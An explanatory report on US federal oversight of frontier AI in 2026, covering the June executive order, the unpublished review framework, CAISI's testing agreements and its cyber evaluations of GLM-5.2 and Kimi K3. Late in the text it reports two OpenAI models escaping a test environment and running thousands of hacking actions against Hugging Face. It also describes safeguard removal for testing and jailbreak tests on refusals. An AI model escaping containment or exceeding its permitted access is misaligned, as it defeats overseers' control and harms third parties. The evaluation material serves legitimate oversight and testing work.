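# US federal oversight of frontier AI and the part AI companies play in reviewing it

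## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States, and what co-review means

Federal oversight of frontier AI is the US government's work to find out what the most capable AI models can do and to limit the harm they cause. No federal law requires a company to get a licence before releasing a model. Officials rely on presidential orders, testing agreements with individual companies, a one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, and powers that Congress gave to agencies for other purposes. The companies take part in much of this oversight. When President Trump wanted a procedure for examining new models before release, he told officials to design it with the developers whose models would be examined.

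A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. The American developers mentioned most often are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX).

The term "covered frontier model" has a narrower meaning. It comes from the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (the "June order") and applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, notes that the order does not define the term. Officials set the threshold through a classified process. A model that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking could therefore be a frontier model without being "covered".

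### Four kinds of legal instrument

A statute is an act of Congress. It binds everyone it covers, including companies, and stays in force until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Statutes tend to outlast the governments that passed them because repeal requires majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or two thirds of each house to override a veto.

Congress gives an agency power over a subject by statute, and the agency sets the detailed requirements by writing rules, also called regulations. A valid rule binds people and courts "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to a 1987 appeals court ruling quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. To make a rule, the agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments from anyone interested (typically for at least 30 days), publish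 its responses, and then wait another 30 days before the rule takes effect. Repealing a rule takes the same steps. A court can throw a rule out if the agency acted arbitrarily or went beyond its powers, and Congress can cancel one by joint resolution.

An executive order is a written directive that the president can issue without consulting the public. It has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on powers that Congress has delegated, according to Richards (2021) in *Executive Orders*. Orders mostly govern officials and agencies and affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee description that the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* calls widely accepted. Any later president can revoke an order with a signature.

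A voluntary agreement binds, at most, the parties that sign it. Unless the text provides a remedy, a company that breaks it faces no penalty under the agreement itself. Trump called the September accord "morally binding", according to the law firm Baker Botts, whose *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Federal oversight of frontier AI relies almost entirely on the two weaker instruments. The June order directs officials and offers companies a voluntary procedure. Published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it expressly withholds authority for any mandatory licensing and gives nobody a right to sue. It could still influence what companies do. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that voluntary frameworks with broad participation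 tend to become expected standards, and that companies which stay out may come under informal pressure. Law firms have an interest in telling clients to take new government programmes seriously, but the mechanism is plausible, and the agencies involved hold other powers over the same companies.

### The federal bodies

Nobody in Washington has sole charge of frontier AI. These are the bodies that matter most:

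- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, advises the president on science and technology, AI included.
- The Office of the National Cyber Director, also in the White House and under Sean Cairncross, coordinates federal policy on cybersecurity.
- The Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick, administers export controls and contains the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency.
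- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the testing centre inside NIST, where government scientists examine AI models for dangerous capabilities.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and in 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.
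- Congress writes the statutes, sets the budgets, and can summon officials and executives to testify.

Other agencies have specific roles. The Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks, share responsibility with the NSA for the June order. The Justice Department prosecutes people who use AI to break into computers.

CAISI is the body closest to the models, and it is small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research, and it had no permanent head. One director lasted only days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above CAISI, took over as acting director,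 according to the Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*

Who CAISI answers to has also become unclear. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff could soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and attention.

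### From the 2023 order to the end of 2026

President Biden signed the first broad executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and his administration set up the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. A consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations formed in 2024 to advise on how to measure AI safety. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said was dangerous and hindered innovation (The National, *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name*, 2026). Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

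Three days later he ordered an AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. By then the institute had dropped "safety" from its name and become CAISI. The plan made policy recommendations, including that the consortium work with industry on a science of AI measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Several states had passed their own AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so in December 2025 Trump directed federal agencies to challenge such laws.

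In 2026 the administration moved back towards examining models before release, this time mostly in the name of cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from safety, in the sense of giving AI systems human values, to security, in the sense of protecting them from attack. Ropes & Gray called the June order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before deployment. As a statement about presidential policy that seems fair, though NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before release. The main moves of the year were these:

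- March: the White House publishes legislative recommendations for a single national standard on AI.
- 29 May: NIST takes the word "safety" out of the consortium's name too.
- 2 June: Trump signs the June order and gives officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models.
- 5 June: in a separate memorandum, he tells the national security agencies to work with industry to get the most advanced models to their staff.
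- June: the Commerce Department temporarily imposes export restrictions affecting Anthropic.
- 1 August: officials complete the review framework, the August framework from here on. An official confirmed this two days later in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the text was still unpublished on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported.
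- 29 September: Trump and the leaders of six companies sign the accord. The same day he orders a change in the government's name for AI.
- October: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy and of a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force. It has 120 days to report, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
- 3 November: Democrats win both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by the count of Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They take control in January 2027.
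- 5 November: the Justice Department announces an AI task force of its own, to coordinate its investigations and prosecutions.
- 3 December: members of the Super Intelligence Force meet the companies that signed the accord and set dates for carrying it out, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

### "Super Intelligence"

In Executive Order 14434, issued on 29 September, President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order's full text appears in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Statutes keep their wording, and agencies need not alter old regulations, contracts or orders. For now, "Super Intelligence" covers whatever the US Code already defines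 as artificial intelligence. Trump gave his science adviser until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

Trump had complained at the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The Hindustan Times interpreted the name change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI. Offices have since been renaming themselves. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* reported that the Pentagon's chief AI office took that name in November, but its programmes continued unchanged. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

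This report keeps the older term "AI", which the statutes and the June order use, and calls the testing centre "CAISI" under all its names. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean an AI that far exceeds human abilities. A reader who saw "SI testing" in a federal document could easily think that officials were testing such a system.

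### Reviewing a policy and testing a model

The word "review" causes more trouble than "SI" does, because people use it for quite different activities.

Companies sometimes review a government procedure or standard that they will have to follow, and ask for changes while it is still a draft. This report calls the arrangement "co-review", which is not an official term. It means that the government and the companies it oversees both examine a safety policy before it is final. A clear case is the June order's instruction to design the review framework "with AI developers".

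Companies also argue for changes during the comment period for an agency rule, but there the agency must publish its proposal, accept comments from anyone, and respond to them publicly. The officials who designed the August framework did not have to do any of this. Outsiders cannot compare the draft sent to the companies with the final text because neither is public.

A government and a company can also test a model together to find out what it can do, for instance whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI tests unreleased models this way with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. The "voluntary review process" that the Congressional Research Service describes under the June order is this kind of testing, and the companies' part is to hand over a model.

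Staff at one AI company can also run their own tests on a rival's model and report what they find, and no government official has to be present. The advantage is that people who build frontier models know a good deal about how they fail. The concern is that the testers compete with the company they are judging, or share its interest in keeping regulators away.

Strictly speaking, co-review means only the review of draft policy. Joint testing and testing between companies are separate activities, but they are much of its subject because the draft policies largely set rules for testing, such as which models the government sees, how long it has them, and who else gets early access. Under the June order, for example, a developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", organisations that receive it ahead of general release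 mainly to strengthen their defences. Co-review would cover the length of that window but not the testing done during it. A company can also take part in one activity without the other, and nothing in the order stops a developer from helping to write the framework and then never submitting a model under it.

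## The June 2026 executive order and its voluntary review framework

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with hacking abilities that no earlier model had matched. At first the company gave it only to selected organisations, so they could strengthen their defences before attackers had anything similar. Fortune (2026) traced the White House's plans for an executive order to that announcement. The June order follows much the same pattern, with the government seeing a dangerous model first and a chosen group of defenders getting it before everyone else.

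The order has three substantive sections. Section 2 directs agencies to protect the government's own computer systems and creates a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 deals with the AI models and fills less than a page of *Executive Order 14409* (2026) as printed in the Federal Register.

### How a model becomes "covered"

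Section 3 gave three officials 60 days to build a test and design a framework. They were the Treasury secretary, the secretary of war (acting through the NSA director) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA). They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary.

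Section 3(a) of the order calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a set of scored tasks. The tasks here are secret, but they might include finding an unknown flaw in a program or breaking into a simulated company network. Officials then set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so they decide how much a company learns.

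The NSA director decides which models count after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon. The officials who build the benchmark must consult the commerce secretary and NIST, but the NSA director does not have to. CAISI is part of NIST, so the civilian scientists who know these models best are not guaranteed a say in the decision.

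The phrase "such a determination" in Section 3(a) is slightly ambiguous, since it could mean the choice of threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both and objects that one official sets the standard and then judges models against it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers. The objection has force because the benchmark is secret, so only a small group of people could notice if it measured the wrong thing.

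The designation does not oblige a developer to do anything. It only identifies the models to which the rest of the framework applies.

### What the 30 days run up to

Under the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose trusted partners.

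Under the order, the access period runs up to the date when developers plan to release the model "to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service and the Federation of American Scientists both read it that way. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. News reports have often described the period instead as the 30 days before public release. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* described 30 days of exclusive government access before models "are released publicly", and CBS News also counted the 30 days back from public release.

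For a company planning a launch, the delay can be longer than 30 days because public release normally comes after the partners have had access, as the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order doesn't limit how long the partner phase lasts.

The review period is at most thirty days, so a developer could offer a week. The order does not require the developer to hold the model back until officials have finished, and it does not let them refuse a release. The Congressional Research Service worried that the review might be too short to find the risks.

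The order also does not contain the word "exclusive", which WIRED used. In May, an industry source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) asked whether a company that had given a model to the US government could still give it to an allied government for that country's own safety tests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the question as unsettled in October.

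### Trusted partners and company secrets

A bank that became a trusted partner might use a covered model to find and fix security flaws in its own software before criminals have an equally capable tool. Section 2 of the order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that should get better cyber tools, including covered models "where appropriate".

The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order does not specify what happens if they disagree, or set criteria for who qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, gives a lurid example of what could go wrong without them, in which the administration makes the Republican National Committee a trusted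 partner before an election and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. The article offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but it is right that the public could not easily find out, because the list of partners is also secret. According to Fortune (2026), smaller labs and makers of open models fear that frameworks settled among a few dominant firms could entrench those firms.

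Developers have secrets to protect, including a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weight files has the model. The order therefore makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves their content to the framework. The requirement on use may be the most sensitive for the NSA, which could use a model that is good at hacking for its own purposes. A rule on use could limit the agency to testing, but the order does not require one that strict.

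The Congressional Research Service pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details of several frontier models would attract attackers. Companies could also face closer questions about how they built and trained their models. If an official leaked a company's secrets, the company could sue only under a contract or another law, because section 5 of the order rules out any enforceable rights under it.

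### What section 3(c) can restrain

According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI" before the order came out, referring to the agency that approves medicines before sale. However, Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models.

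Because of the clause, an official who cited section 3 as authority for ordering a company to wait for approval would be contradicting that section. A company with some other ground for going to court could point that out to the judge.

But the clause limits only how people may read "this section". It takes no power away from any agency, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority agencies hold under other laws. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's conduct a stark contradiction of 3(c). That goes too far as a legal claim, since the department was not relying on section 3. It is much more convincing as a description of companies' position, because a promise that section 3 creates no licence is of limited comfort to a company that fears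 a different power.

Section 3(c) also does not stop an official from asking a company to delay a launch, because a request is not a licensing requirement, even when the company feels that it cannot refuse. The clause cannot bind Congress, which could later attach a legal duty to the benchmarks and review process that Ropes & Gray described as "significant institutional architecture".

Lennett quotes two critics of the order. Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed it as voluntary and said it does almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a fiction and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI development. Both could be right, because Sanders was talking about what the text requires, which is very little, and Thierer was talking about what officials might do with it.

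### Gold Eagle, the cybersecurity clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators, whose participation is voluntary. The clearinghouse, which the White House named Gold Eagle, coordinates the search for vulnerabilities so that teams do not interfere with each other, confirms reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute patches. The Next Web's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) treated Gold Eagle as the companion to the review framework, which identifies models powerful enough to need review before release.

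The Treasury is an odd choice to lead the clearinghouse, since most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* attributed the choice to the importance of protecting banks and to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's already active role in talks with AI developers. The order provides no new funds, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

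### From the May draft to the signed order

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with technology executives present, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Several outlets reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks had pressed Trump to stop the order. According to Axios, all three spoke with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Fortune credited the successful last-minute push to Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, which drew on Politico, Sacks argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary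 system might later become mandatory. Semafor added that the opponents found allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. A more mundane explanation also circulated, that some of the chief executives could not come and Trump would have had to pose with their deputies.

The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, as had part of Trump's movement, and more than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged him to sign. WIRED credited White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, along with Bessent and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, with reviving the order. Trump signed it in private on 2 June.

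Gizmodo published the leaked draft in full, so anyone can compare the two texts. Only two changes have any substance:

- The draft gave the government access for up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners. The signed order allows up to 30.
- The draft told officials to consult the director of NIST. The signed order has them consult the commerce secretary, acting through that director.

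The rest, including section 3(c), is nearly word for word the same. So there is no new wording to address the fear that the system would become mandatory, perhaps the most serious of Sacks's reported objections.

Some industry officials had wanted the 90 days cut to 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR's managing director Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, judged that Sacks had perhaps won the battle over the delay but "lost the war". The order's text makes that hard to dispute. Still, two months is a long time for companies that release new models several times a year, and they were probably glad to get it back.

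### The August framework: official statements and leaks

Officials have confirmed very little about the August framework except that they finished it on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported a White House official's statement that talks with industry about the next steps were under way. The official said the administration was dealing with "many more" companies than the three that had commented on a draft (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). When asked about publication, the official answered that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

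That remark implies that the framework itself is unclassified. The order uses the word "classified" for the benchmarking process, and Axios reported that the threshold is also classified. The White House is therefore choosing to withhold the framework, which it can do because the order does not require publication.

The rest comes from leaks, mostly by people who attended or heard about White House meetings with companies on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that staff would not let attendees scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. The accounts agree fairly well, but outsiders cannot check them against the text.

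Axios's earlier *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meetings, gave the leaked definition of a covered frontier model: a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the weights. If the leak is accurate, the framework departs from the order, which refers to "AI models" without distinction and calls for measuring only their cyber capabilities. The leaked definition is narrower because it leaves out open models, but it may also be wider, since "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The framework reportedly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. It is unclear, perhaps even to the companies,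 how that fits with a secret numerical threshold.

The exemption for open models is the most surprising of the leaked terms. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and alter them, and the developer cannot take them back. That makes a check before release more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The framework reportedly provides that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies the framework might cover open models later. American companies also heard that Chinese open models would not be tested, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. A voluntary scheme was unlikely to reach them anyway. A source told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the scheme depends on companies wanting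 to be in Washington's "good graces", which China does not care about.

The reported security terms are more concrete. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and log everyone who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to hand over versions as close as possible to the public release. Testers would then examine something very like the product, but a company with a launch date would have little time left to fix what they find.

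The companies also noticed that the final framework has no procedure for them to report publicly on incidents their models cause before release, according to Axios. In July, two OpenAI models had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over about five days, Mitchell reported. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to such incidents, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or safeguards. They are separate from the August framework, no part of which was published with them.

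The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote on 13 October, and no part of it appears to have come out since. Its defenders cite national security and point out that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. That distinction is sound, because publishing the test could let developers train their models to pass it or show an enemy what the NSA looks for, whereas an enemy would probably gain much less from learning which office a company should call. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the benchmark secret and adding a public screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review.

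### One model's path to release

Suppose an American developer is about to finish training a closed model, Model H, in early 2027. The steps below come from the order, but the dates are invented.

On 11 January the developer contacts the government to ask whether H is covered. It could skip this step without penalty under the order. Its own tests may show that H finds a third more software flaws than the previous model, but the developer cannot tell from this whether H is covered, because it does not know the NSA's tasks or the score at which a model is covered. According to Axios, some companies were unsure in September even how to contact the government.

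On 1 February the NSA director decides that H is covered. The order sets no deadline for this decision, so three weeks is a guess. Officials may give the result without the reasons, and the order offers no appeal. The developer therefore may not know whether H passed the threshold narrowly or by a wide margin. If it passed narrowly, weakening a few of its hacking skills might have kept it below the threshold.

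On 8 February the developer gives the government a nearly finished version. Here too it could refuse or offer only ten days, but it agrees to the full 30, which end on 10 March. In that time officials discover that H can break into a common type of server, and they ask for stronger safeguards, which the developer may refuse to add. The two sides also agree on a list of partners: a bank, a hospital group and a company that runs part of the electricity grid. The developer can object to a name, but there are no published criteria it can cite, and it can't know whether a rival got easier terms.

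The partners receive H on 10 March and spend four weeks looking for security flaws in their own systems. General release follows on 7 April, 58 days after the handover and 86 days after the first contact. If the 30 days ended at public release, as many news reports said, the public would have received H on 10 March.

Under the order, the developer could have abandoned the process and released H at any point. It is less clear how free a company would feel to do so, and there is one real case to judge by. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 broadly on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration's approval for a broad launch was reported on 8 July, twelve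 days after the planned date. The August framework did not yet exist and nothing in the June order required OpenAI to wait, but the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic two weeks before the launch.

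## How government testers examine models before release

Federal scientists had access to unreleased models almost two years before the June order. On 29 August 2024 CAISI, then still the AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let its staff examine each company's major new models before and after release. The staff planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work closely with the British institute, AISI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The two institutes soon tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release, and AISI announced the evaluation that December.

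On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST did not say which terms had changed, but its 2024 and 2026 announcements differ in emphasis. In 2024 it wrote mostly about safety risks and how to reduce them, while in 2026 it stressed national security, added international AI competition to the things officials wanted to understand, and did not mention the British.

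### What the agreements commit anyone to

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do together. Some memoranda are binding contracts, but many are not, depending on their wording. NIST's announcements summarise the wording of the 2024 agreements but don't reproduce it. NIST refers to the 2026 documents only as "agreements".

CAISI has signed at least one agreement of a more formal type, with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computation across organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* identifies the agreement as a CRADA, a research contract that federal laboratories can sign with outsiders under a 1986 statute. The laboratory can contribute staff and equipment under a CRADA, but not money.

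NIST can sign such documents because its governing statute lets it enter research arrangements with companies. A later law, in force since the start of 2021, directs it to develop measurements and voluntary standards for AI. These laws allow NIST to cooperate with a developer but not to demand a model. CAISI has an even weaker legal basis because Congress has never written its duties into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A commerce secretary could give the work to someone else, unless Congress passes one of the bills that would make the centre permanent.

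The public terms are fairly general. CAISI gets access to models before and after release, does joint research with the companies and sends them feedback. People from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. The announcements don't specify how many days the testers get, whether CAISI needs a developer's consent to publish, or how a company can leave.

A company can almost certainly leave its testing agreement with CAISI. Developers work with CAISI "on a voluntary basis", according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, and no law requires them to submit a model. If the unpublished agreement has a notice period, a company that left early might breach it, but CAISI still couldn't make it hand over its next model. A company can also ignore CAISI's findings. NIST wrote in May that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can tell a developer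 about a dangerous flaw but can't make it fix the flaw or delay the launch. However, CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which restricted exports of Anthropic's models in June, and that might make a developer less willing to ignore a warning.

### From handover to feedback

Government testers can examine a model without having its weights. For a July 2026 report on a Chinese model, CAISI used cloud services to test OpenAI and Anthropic models for comparison, sending in tasks and receiving answers. Classified testing presumably needs another arrangement, since officials cannot send secret test questions to a company's ordinary servers.

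Developers often give testers a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public version will have, or with none at all. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write a working cyberattack learns little from a refusal, because an attacker may later find a way around it. The safeguards to remove include both system-level safeguards, which are separate filters that screen requests and answers, and model-level safeguards, which are the model's trained tendency to refuse.

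According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the companies' system-level filters were off for the July report, but the models' trained refusals were still in place. The scores could therefore understate what someone who gets past the refusals could do with those models. NIST mentioned "removed" safeguards in May, so CAISI may have seen less restricted versions in unpublished work.

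CAISI divides the testing among small teams. The cyber team measures how well models find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. A chemistry and biology team tests abilities such as designing biological molecules. The Frontier Assessment team works with the companies on pre-release evaluations.

Evaluators from other parts of government can take part by giving feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes. CAISI's evaluation partners include the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Their staff can recognise a dangerous answer, for example about nuclear materials, that a computer scientist at NIST might miss.

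It is less clear who leads the classified testing. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would oversee testing of the three companies' models in classified environments. But CAISI's published mandate is to lead "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Perhaps CAISI runs the unclassified tests and the security agencies run the classified ones, with some staff working on both. The June order has since given the NSA a classified benchmark of its own.

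The results go back to the developer, which decides what to do about them. Developers also give information to the government. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes how the company uses its experience of running AI systems to improve the government's testing methods. That help is probably valuable to a small agency, but it also means the company influences how CAISI tests the company's own models.

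By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's description of the work also covers models already on the market, so not all of the evaluations were necessarily done before release.

### Two published evaluations

CAISI's methods are visible mainly in its reports on Chinese models, whose weights it can download without anyone's agreement. The most detailed report of 2026 is its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June. CAISI's staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on cloud servers under CAISI's control. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly.

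The main hacking test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen "flags" mark its progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. The score is the percentage of flags captured across all 41 flaws.

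CAISI also used CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, and PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |

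Mythos Preview is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and somewhat behind it on the puzzles. The NSA must set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and which models exceed it will depend on the tasks chosen. The mathematics tests were no use for ranking, since every model in the comparison scored 95% or more.

Private tests can show that a model performs worse than its developer claims. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own software test, which no developer could have trained on.

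CAISI compares models over time by putting their results on a single scale. It uses a method based on item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate a candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model that scores 400 points higher on this scale has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1) would become about 91% (10 to 1). By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

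In the safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. Yet it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but don't state any bad intent. The model's refusals seem to have depended more on whether a request sounded criminal than on what the work could be used for.

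A second report, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI and the British institute wrote it together, and it came out on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for publishing the weights. The testers used ExploitBench and a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on the network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

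Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, which the best models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers acknowledged several limits. The simulated network had no defenders, models faced no consequences for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a route through. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability also rested on ExploitBench alone. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in this report and 21.4% in the earlier one, a difference larger than the earlier report's margin of error, so small gaps between models in different reports don't mean much.

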